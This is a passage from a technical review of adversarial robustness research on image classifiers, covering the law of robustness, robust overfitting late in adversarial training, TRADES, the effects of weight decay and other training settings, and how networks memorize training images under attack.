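In the Gaussian model, a classifier with only d weights is enough, and the only difficulty is a lack of data. In Li and colleagues' worst cases, unlimited data would not help a network that is too small. Both results are proven, so the open question is which one better describes photographs. Li and colleagues' lower bounds apply to the hardest data that meets their assumptions, and photographs could be much easier. The small gain that Mądry and colleagues got from a much wider network is evidence against size being the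 main obstacle on CIFAR-10. But they kept the 50,000 training images fixed, so a lack of data may have hidden the benefit of a larger network. Separating the two effects requires experiments that vary both network size and the amount of data, as later work on scaling laws did.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a much milder requirement on network size by measuring robustness differently. They used the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function with a small L is smooth, so small changes to an image can't alter its output much.

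Their law applies to a function with p parameters trained on n examples with d entries each, where the labels contain random noise. If the function fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, then L must be at least about √(nd/p), up to log factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of both Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function of many inputs takes almost the same value nearly everywhere. Any particular smooth function therefore has only a tiny chance of matching n random labels, at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of functions with p parameters contains roughly e^p that differ meaningfully, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This requirement is close to the best possible, since Bubeck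 and Sellke also describe a smooth function that fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters.

They compared the law with real networks in a discussion they called highly speculative. If MNIST images vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, the law requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust test accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion.

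The comparison is loose because the law relates smoothness to the fit on training data, not to robust test accuracy. It also uses squared error and ℓ2 distance, while the experiments used classification and ℓ∞ changes. Under the law, more training data makes a network of a given size less smooth because there is more noise to fit, whereas in the Gaussian model more data makes the classifier more robust. The law does not apply to the averaging classifier in that model because that classifier never tries to fit individual labels.

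von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, adapted the law to classifiers. The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores means little, because multiplying every score by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any answer. They used the average distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. Fitting noisy data while keeping this distance large again takes about n × d parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, which followed much the same trend as test accuracy. An average can still hide many images that lie very close to the boundary, and those are the ones an attacker exploits.

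Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, February 2026) gave a partial answer. It showed that a sufficiently smooth function that fits its training labels too closely must have a higher loss under attack on new data than on training data. No function can get its average squared error on new data below the noise level. A function that fits its training labels too closely has a training error below that level, and if the function is smooth, a small attack can't raise that error by much.

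The difference this argument guarantees is largest when there is no attack and shrinks as the attack grows, so it describes ordinary overfitting and doesn't explain why attacks make the gap on CIFAR-10 so much wider. More and colleagues also obtained a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d) for any data distribution, the same rate as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 3,072 pixel values, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this growth has almost no practical effect. For functions with a low loss under attack, their bound also depends on the size of the attack. They ran no experiments, and their bounds don't include the number of parameters.

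*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open because their proof requires a limit on the size of the weights. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) studies the law for another family of data distributions.

Both the original law and the result of More and colleagues apply only to functions whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke noted that the law might not apply to a smaller network if training stopped once its error reached that level. They saw support for this in 2020 experiments by Rice and colleagues, in which stopping adversarial training early improved robust accuracy on new images.

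## 2020: robust accuracy is found to fall late in training

### The learning curve on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues began those experiments by repeating Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training. They trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs on images attacked with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and tracked its accuracy under the same attack on training and test images. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Such cuts are standard because large steps make quick progress early on, and smaller steps later let the network fit the training images more closely.

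Just after the first learning-rate cut, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8%, the highest of the run. It then fell, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The final network correctly classified about 820 fewer of the 10,000 test images under attack than the version from just after epoch 100.

Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% at the robust peak to 86.6% at the end of training. Anyone tracking only the training loss and clean accuracy would have missed the fall in robust accuracy.

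The fall also occurs under stronger attacks than PGD. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, for 200 epochs. Its accuracy fell between the best and final checkpoints, from 52.64% to 44.92% under ten-step PGD and from 47.74% to 41.84% under AutoAttack. The timing is also repeatable. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a similar network for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

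### Other datasets and training attacks

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits on the attacker. In the table, "best" is the highest robust test accuracy at any checkpoint, and "final" is the mean and standard deviation over the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255. The ℓ2 limit is 128/255 on the three smaller datasets.

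| Dataset | Norm | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% ± 0.40 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 74.8% | 73.6% ± 0.27 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% ± 0.41 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% ± 0.46 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% ± 0.39 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 43.2% | 37.5% ± 0.09 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% ± 8.87 | 22.8 |
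| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% ± 1.16 | 31.8 |

On SVHN, the decline began before any cut in the learning rate, and under the ℓ2 limit it began after only nine epochs. Rice and colleagues started the SVHN training at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 run reached only at epoch 100. They think the decline begins once the learning rate is low enough, with or without a sudden cut.

The ImageNet falls are the largest and the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training two published robust networks instead of training new ones from scratch. The ℓ∞ network started at 33.6% robust accuracy and rose to 37.3% before it declined. Its accuracy then varied so much between epochs that the final figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points. The highest point of such a noisy curve is partly luck, which exaggerates the fall.

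Clean accuracy on ImageNet also dropped, from 63.0% to an average of 49.5%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had risen. The ImageNet networks were getting worse even on unperturbed images, so unstable training may explain part of their decline. Rice and colleagues also report the ℓ2 limit inconsistently, as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. Their training attack used steps of length 0.5, which makes sense only for a limit of 3.

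Robust accuracy also falls when the classifier is trained with one-step FGSM, so training on PGD is not the cause. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained classifier's robust accuracy under PGD fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Catastrophic overfitting did not cause this fall, because Rice and colleagues had reduced the FGSM step size to 7/255 to prevent it.

### Choosing when to stop

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network regularly during training and keeping the version with the best robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this recovers the 8.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by half a point.

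The "best" figures in the table may be too high, because Rice and colleagues picked those checkpoints by their scores on the test images. Choosing the highest of 200 test scores favours checkpoints that happen to do well on those particular images.

To see how much choosing a checkpoint on the test images inflated robust accuracy, they set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the 1,000. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, only 0.2 points below the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test images themselves.

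A sample of 1,000 images can locate the peak even though chance shifts its measured accuracy by about 1.6 points. Every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so an unusually easy or hard sample moves the whole curve up or down and leaves the peak in roughly the same place. Rice and colleagues ran this check only on CIFAR-10. It would probably work less well on their ImageNet networks, where accuracy fluctuated much more.

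Early stopping recovers the peak robust accuracy but does not raise it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central problem in adversarial training and describes early stopping and averaging a network's parameters over time as partial remedies.

### TRADES

The discovery changed how researchers saw the progress made since 2017. The best-known improvement on Mądry and colleagues' method was TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES won a 2018 robust-classifier competition that received about 2,000 submissions.

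TRADES treats robust error as the sum of two kinds of error. A classifier may get the unaltered image wrong, or it may get it right but have a decision boundary so close that a permitted change crosses it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate why reducing one can increase the other with points on a line whose correct label alternates between bands of width ε. A classifier that gets every unaltered point right has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker can push any point into the next band. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

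TRADES therefore has a separate term for each kind of error. For an image x with label y, its loss is

L(θ, x, y) + β × [ max over δ in Δ of D(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. In practice D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical. The second term does not include the correct label y, so it penalizes the network for changing its prediction under attack even if the original prediction was wrong.

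Suppose a network gives a blurry image of a frog a 60% probability of being a frog. PGD training would push that probability towards 100% on the attacked image. The second term of TRADES is already at its minimum if the probabilities on the attacked image match those on the unaltered image, and only the first term pushes the 60% higher.

The training program finds δ with PGD, starting from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. It can't start from the unaltered image because D is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

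The trade-off parameter β sets how much the second term counts. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.) On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Their main result came from a wide network with β = 6, which reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network had reached 47.04% under the same attack, so the gain of almost ten points looked like a major advance. The new network misclassified more unaltered images, 15.1% compared with 12.7%, but the share of all images that were classified correctly until the attack altered them fell from 40.3% to 28.3%.

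### How much of the gain came from stopping early

The published TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended training at epoch 76, very close to the best stopping point. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for the full length of Mądry and colleagues' schedule, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4%.

They then applied early stopping to plain PGD training too. In their headline comparison, it reached 56.8% robust accuracy, against 56.6% for TRADES. These two figures come from slightly different attacks, but PGD training also did better when the attack was the same. Under the attack that Zhang and colleagues used, it had 57.7% robust accuracy and TRADES had 56.6%. Under Rice and colleagues' own attack, which was a little stronger, the figures were 56.8% and 55.0%.

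Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the gains reported for newer methods over PGD training. Robust accuracy rises and then falls by eight percentage points during training, and researchers had been comparing methods stopped at different times. The choice of when to stop could easily affect the results more than the choice of method.

### Weight decay and other training settings

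Early stopping did not explain all of the improvement since 2017, because even at the end of training, Rice and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 48.6%, higher than Mądry and colleagues had reported that year. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for other causes in the settings that researchers rarely discuss. They listed 21 adversarial training methods, which trained for between 30 and 300 epochs. Only two, TRADES and Rice and colleagues' method, stopped training early.

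The most important setting turned out to be weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The 21 methods used three different values. Pang and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with each of them, and kept the best checkpoint every time:

| Training method | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | AutoAttack accuracy |
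|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| PGD | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| PGD | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50% | 54.60% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04% | 57.41% | 53.83% |

For PGD training, going from the smallest value to the largest raised accuracy by more than seven points under PGD attack and almost six under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so researchers tuning for it would have had no reason to prefer one value over another.

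Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. The largest weight decay still gave the most robust network when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, so the timing of overfitting does not fully explain its advantage.

These results also change how TRADES compares with PGD training. Zhang and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0002 for TRADES, and Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005 for PGD training, a difference that favoured PGD. With equal weight decay, TRADES is 1.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack and about two points less accurate on clean images. TRADES seems to make networks more robust, but by far less than the ten points in the original comparison. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 helps PGD training more than switching to TRADES does.

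Batch size, the number of images in each training step, also affects robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 128 to 512 with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, the wide network's accuracy under PGD fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss. A new method that beats a published baseline by two or three points may therefore do so only because of its training settings.

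### Gentler learning-rate schedules

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks right after a sudden cut in the learning rate, so Rice and colleagues tested whether four gentler schedules would avoid the later fall on a ResNet-18. One lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it in a straight line between epochs 100 and 150, and one followed a cosine curve down to zero. The fourth, a cyclic schedule, raised the rate steadily to 0.2 and then brought it back to zero.

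All of these schedules still led to robust overfitting, and none reached as high a peak in robust accuracy as the sudden cut. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding the problem, with its best checkpoint near the end of the run, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse. A short cyclic run can work as early stopping if the right number of epochs is chosen in advance. With FGSM training, a 50-epoch run ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run.

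Reducing the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 at epoch 100 raised peak robust accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%, while reducing it only to 0.05 lowered the peak to 50.7%.

Changing the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates has not removed the decline either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a recent alternative to the usual stochastic gradient descent (SGD). After 10 to 15 epochs on CIFAR-10, networks trained with Muon had about 40% to 44% accuracy under a combination of several attack types, compared with 25% to 35% for those trained with SGD. Several Muon runs still overfitted later, and the paper recommends early stopping based on robust accuracy on held-out images.

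### Wider networks and double descent

Double descent, the second fall in test error as networks grow, is one reason to prefer very large networks in ordinary training. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of many widths to see whether test error under attack follows the same pattern.

As width increased, robust test accuracy at the end of training improved, got worse and then improved again, a pattern called double descent. The turning point came at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images. The widest network that was feasible to run, with a factor of 20, reached 58.2% at its best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end. The standard network, with a factor of 10, reached 56.8% and 48.6%. Doubling the width improved both figures but still left a fall of seven points. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*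 (2020) derives double descent mathematically for a much simpler adversarially trained model, though for its error on unaltered data.

Widening a network and training it for longer both let it fit more complicated patterns. In these experiments, however, extra width improved robust accuracy, while extra epochs reduced it. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

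Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue instead, in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, that robust overfitting is the middle part of a double descent over time, and that Rice and colleagues stopped training too soon to see the rest. They kept the learning rate fixed and trained for far longer than usual. In a fairly wide network, robust test error fell, rose and then, after about 1,000 epochs, began to fall again. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and the rise, and a small one kept improving throughout. Networks in ordinary training show the same three patterns when many of their training labels are wrong.

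The two observations are compatible, because Rice and colleagues' main runs lasted only 200 epochs. The longer runs show that the decline need not be permanent. But waiting for a recovery takes at least five times as much computation as a standard run, while early stopping avoids the decline without extra computation.

### Penalties, altered images and extra data

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of the parameters to the loss, and an ℓ2 penalty, which has the same effect as weight decay here, adds the sum of their squares. Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Semi-supervised training added 500,000 web images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

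| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Semi-supervised training | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Rice and colleagues report two different final robust accuracies for the ℓ2 penalty, both well below that of early stopping. Strong penalties closed the gap between training and test images only by constraining the network so much that it did badly on both. Weak penalties left the overfitting in place. Cutout had the same problem, though longer patches made the decline milder.

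Mixup did better at preventing the decline. Robust test accuracy rose fairly steadily, though noisily, during training, but the final network's robust accuracy was about two points lower than with early stopping, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. Combining any of these four remedies with early stopping gave a best checkpoint at most 0.4 points above early stopping alone.

Extra images gave a much larger gain than any other remedy, making the best checkpoint 6.5 points more robust than with early stopping alone. Robust accuracy also did not decline steadily, but it varied by almost ten points between epochs even after training accuracy had levelled off. Because of this variation, the average at the end was no better than early stopping, and choosing a good checkpoint still mattered. The result fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more data.

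### Larger perturbations, larger falls

The fall depends strongly on how much the attacker may change each image. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, and found that robust overfitting was more severe at the larger limits and fairly mild at 2/255. Dong, Xu and colleagues saw no decline when the limit was small. Dong, Liu and Shang found the same dependence using only 5,000 training images. In their experiments, the decline disappeared when the limit was zero, which is ordinary training.

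Rice and colleagues' SVHN results show the same pattern. Accuracy at the best checkpoint was 74.8% under their ℓ2 attack and 61.0% under their stronger ℓ∞ attack, and it later fell by 1.2 and 6.6 points respectively. Long training and a large network are therefore not enough to cause robust overfitting. Any explanation must account for why fitting the training images more closely becomes harmful only when the attacker can change them by a large enough amount.

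## 2021 to 2026: what networks memorize in adversarial training

By the end of adversarial training, a large network correctly classifies nearly all its training images under PGD attack, even though training computes new perturbations at every step. In 200 epochs, the network trains on about 200 attacked versions of each image, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and it usually classifies the next version correctly too.

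The network might have memorized the images, storing a label for the whole perturbation set around each one, or it might have memorized the perturbations, so that it can handle only the kinds of change that PGD makes. Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case of memorizing perturbations. Researchers can tell the two apart by attacking the training images with a method not used in training. A network that has memorized the images should withstand the new attack.

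### Training on random labels

To measure how much a network can memorize under attack, Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a wide residual network against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. No pattern in the images predicts the random labels, so the network can fit them only by memorizing each image.

With TRADES, the network fitted random labels as well as true ones. These results are for training without weight decay or altered copies of the images:

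| Training labels | Clean accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| Random | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |

The network trained on random labels resists attack on almost every training image but has not learned to tell a frog from a truck. High robust accuracy on training images therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful for new images.

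PGD training fitted the random labels at ε = 1/255 but failed at 2/255 and above. Larger networks, other optimizers and other learning rates did not help. TRADES had fitted the same labels, so the network was large enough and the problem lay in the training method.

The TRADES loss has a separate term for unaltered images. During roughly the first 25 epochs of TRADES training, clean accuracy on the training images rose while robust accuracy did not. The network first memorized each image, then extended its label to nearby inputs. PGD training uses only attacked images, and its gradient is unstable because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the parameters change slightly. To check this explanation, Dong and colleagues started PGD training with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones. With this change, PGD training fitted the random labels.

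These experiments show how much a network can memorize, but it may memorize less when the labels are true. When only some of the labels were random, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the wrong ones, so it seems to learn real patterns first. Ordinary training settings also make memorizing harder. Random crops, flips and weight decay together cut TRADES's robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.55% to 69.62%, although Dong and colleagues describe the effect of these settings as insignificant.

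### Images that are hard for every network

With true labels, some training images are much harder to fit under attack than others. Dong and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random starting parameters and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means the networks agreed on which image was harder in about 92% of pairs. For two networks of different designs, the coefficient was 0.78, or agreement on about 89% of pairs. The difficulty therefore comes mostly from the images rather than from chance in training.

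Dong and colleagues argue that robust overfitting comes from training the network to fit ambiguous images to one-hot labels, which assign 100% probability to one class and zero to the rest. Some photographs are ambiguous before any attack, and others become ambiguous after the worst permitted change. A good classifier would give these images uncertain predictions, but the training loss penalizes anything short of full confidence in the label. Late in training, the network can reduce this loss only by memorizing the images, which makes its predictions on new ones worse. This explains why robust overfitting disappears when ε, the maximum size of the change, is small, because a small change rarely makes a clear image ambiguous.

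Temporal ensembling, the proposed remedy, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image. After each epoch, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest prediction. The loss also penalizes predictions on the attacked image that differ from this average. For an easy image, the average soon approaches the one-hot label, so the penalty has little effect. For a hard image, the average stays uncertain, so the penalty discourages the network from fitting the one-hot label.

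On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, temporal ensembling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the end of training. Final clean accuracy fell from 84.82% to 82.79%. The method thus removed most of the late decline in robust accuracy, and its best checkpoint beat the early-stopped baseline by almost three points.

The success of temporal ensembling is only moderate evidence for the one-hot explanation. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, had a final accuracy of 44.39%, so the choice of which labels to soften does seem to matter. But a method that combined a second network's predictions with averaged parameters finished at 49.83%, slightly above temporal ensembling. Averaging of any kind may help for reasons unrelated to hard images.

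### Why ordinary networks memorize rare examples

In ordinary training, memorizing unusual images can be useful. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how strongly a network memorizes the label of training example i:

memorization of i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

A photograph has a memorization score of 0.75 if networks classify it correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it isn't.

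Feldman treated each class as a mixture of many small groups, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. If a group makes up 1/50,000 of all images, a training set of 50,000 images will typically contain one example of it, and the network can classify the rest of the group only by learning from that example. Other lone examples are outliers or mistakes, and memorizing them is useless. The network can't distinguish these from the useful ones, so the best strategy is to memorize them all.

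The benefit for each group is tiny, but there can be many groups. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their group. A learner that doesn't fit these examples loses about seven percentage points of accuracy. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15%.

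Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorization by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard datasets and comparing networks trained with a given image to networks trained without it. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,298 ImageNet test images whose classification depended heavily on a single memorized training image, usually one that looked very similar.

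Feldman also showed that the average memorization score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. If "correct" means "correct under PGD", the first probability averages out to robust training accuracy and the second to robust accuracy on unseen images, so the average score is the robust generalization gap. For Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the average is about 0.5, which means that leaving an image out of training would lower its chance of being classified correctly under PGD by about 50 percentage points on average.

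### Memorizing rare examples under attack

In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that memorizing atypical images brings almost no robustness on similar new ones. They used Feldman and Zhang's scores to pick out the atypical training images in CIFAR-100 (about 40% of the training set) and the test images that depended on them. After PGD training, a ResNet-18 had about 80% robust accuracy on the atypical training images, and a wider network had nearly 100%. On the matching test images, clean accuracy rose to about 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10%.

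Xu and colleagues explain this with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. Each rare group is like a dataset of one or two examples, which may be enough for clean accuracy but is far too few for robust accuracy. Robust accuracy on these test images was low from the start, so they can't account for much of the late decline.

Memorizing atypical images in adversarial training may lower accuracy on typical ones. When Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 without any atypical images, it had 92% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all the atypical images included, these fell to 85% and 44%, even though the training set was larger. Ordinary training on the same images did not cause a similar drop. One of the atypical images was a plate that looked much like an apple. A network that memorizes this image and everything within ε of it as a plate may start to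 confuse apples with plates.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training. They then trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. On those 5,000 images, the first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second had 0%. A network that had never seen the easiest 5,000 images still had substantial robust accuracy on them.

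The contrast arises partly because these images were selected as the hardest for networks to learn. Removing all 5,000 at once also removes any that resemble each other, so the test probably overstates how much the network's robustness on each image depends on training on that particular image. Still, the test shows that the network is robust on these images because it trained on them or on similar ones.

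Lee and colleagues also found that memorization began as robust test accuracy started to fall, after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100. At that point, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise, while accuracy on the easiest 10,000 did not change. Training without the hardest 10,000 raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing more images than that began to reduce robust accuracy.

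In another experiment, they gave random labels to the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10's training images (5,000 images). Robust test accuracy hardly changed, so the correct labels for these images apparently helped robustness no more than random ones.

### How a memorized wrong label creates adversarial examples

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proved that fitting even a few wrong labels can destroy robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy high. If a classifier fits a mislabelled training image, an attacker can fool it on any nearby image by changing that image into the mislabelled one.

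Suppose the data falls into 100 equally common clusters, each belonging to one class and small enough that an attacker can move any example to any other in the same cluster. Suppose also that 1% of training labels are wrong. By the theorem, about 76,000 training examples are enough for at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. In that case, any classifier that fits all the training labels has zero robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy can still be close to 100%, because each region it misclassifies may be as small as a single point.

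Photographs do not form such tight clusters. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can turn one photograph into another only if no pixel value differs by more than eight levels, which almost never happens. The theorem may still apply in a looser sense, because images that are far apart in pixel values can be close in a network's internal representations. In an experiment with noisy copies of two MNIST digits, Sanyal and colleagues found that the representations of successful adversarial examples clustered around those of mislabelled training examples.

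They also argue, in apparent conflict with Dong and colleagues' results, that adversarial training avoids memorizing wrong labels. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000. Ordinary training fitted all of these labels. The adversarially trained network failed to fit only 997 images, 994 of which had random labels, so it must have fitted about 8,000 of the random labels. Adversarial training therefore resists wrong labels more than ordinary training does, but it still memorizes most of them.

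Sanyal and colleagues focus on wrong labels, some of which they found in CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues' argument also covers labels that are correct but too confident for an attacked image.

### A classifier that stores a region around each image

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked how a network can do well on clean test images and attacked training images but badly on attacked test images. Their simplest model starts with an ordinary classifier that is accurate on clean images but easy to attack. It then adds one rule for each training image:

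- If the input is within ε of a training image, give that image's stored label.
- Otherwise, give the ordinary classifier's answer.

The rules never conflict if images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. Suppose the ordinary classifier has 95% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. An attacked training image is always within ε of the original, so the stored label applies and robust training accuracy is 100%. A new, unaltered image is almost never that close to a training image, so the ordinary classifier handles it and clean test accuracy is about 95%. An attacked new image also goes to the ordinary classifier, which misclassifies it, so robust test accuracy is about zero.

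Memorizing the regions around the training images gives almost no robustness elsewhere because each image has so many pixels. With ε = 8/255, the regions around two images overlap only if every one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by at most 16 levels. The classifier has memorized the images rather than particular perturbations, so it is right on every permitted change to the 50,000 training images, whichever attack is used, but this gives it no robustness on new images.

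A network can add these rules with about as many parameters as there are pixel values in the whole training set. A truly robust classifier can need exponentially many in Li and colleagues' worst cases. Li and Li suggest that training reaches the memorizing solution because it is so much smaller. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust training accuracy rose from 64.19% to 99.57% as they made a network ten times wider, so fitting the attacked images seems to take a large network.

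### How training could arrive at memorization

The stored-region classifier shows that memorizing is possible, but not that gradient descent would lead to it. Li and Li therefore analysed training in a second model. Each example consists of several patches. One contains a signal that points in opposite directions for the two classes. The rest contain random noise that differs in every example and is unrelated to the label. The training attack can weaken the signal almost to nothing, but can't alter the noise.

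They proved that a two-layer network goes through three phases:

1. It starts to learn the signal, which is the strongest pattern in the unaltered examples. This is enough for clean accuracy.
2. Learning of the signal stalls. On attacked examples almost none of it is left, so strengthening the network's response to it barely lowers the loss.
3. The network memorizes the noise in each training example. The attack leaves this noise intact, so it identifies the example and lets the network recover the right label.

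The noise in a new example was not in the training data. The network can classify the unaltered version correctly from the signal, but it has nothing else to use once the attack removes the signal.

Li and Li simulated this with 20 training examples. The network had 100% robust accuracy on them, but on test examples it had 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy. The low robust test accuracy was unavoidable because they set the attack limit equal to the length of the signal. An attacker could therefore erase the signal, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy. The simulation supports their account of memorization, but not the claim that training misses an existing robust solution.

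Real attacks can alter every pixel, including whatever detail the network uses to recognize a training image. Li and Li's model applies to photographs only if some of that detail survives. This is plausible at 8/255, since people can still easily recognize the individual photograph, but Li and Li assume it and don't prove it.

If a network is more robust on training images because it memorized them, making it forget them should barely reduce its robustness on new images. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) reports such an experiment, in which the training program repeatedly erased some parameters in the later layers. Robust training accuracy fell from 92% to 69%, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy shrank from 47.56 points to about 12.54. By subtraction, robust test accuracy rose from about 44% to 56%.

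### Attacking the training images in other ways

Most of this evidence shows that robustness depends on having seen particular images, but not whether it extends to other attacks on those images. Dong and colleagues provide a limited check. They trained with the TRADES attack, which ignores the correct label, but tested with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which uses it. Robust accuracy on the training images was still above 99%, with true or random labels. But the two attacks are similar, with the same perturbation limit, step size and number of steps.

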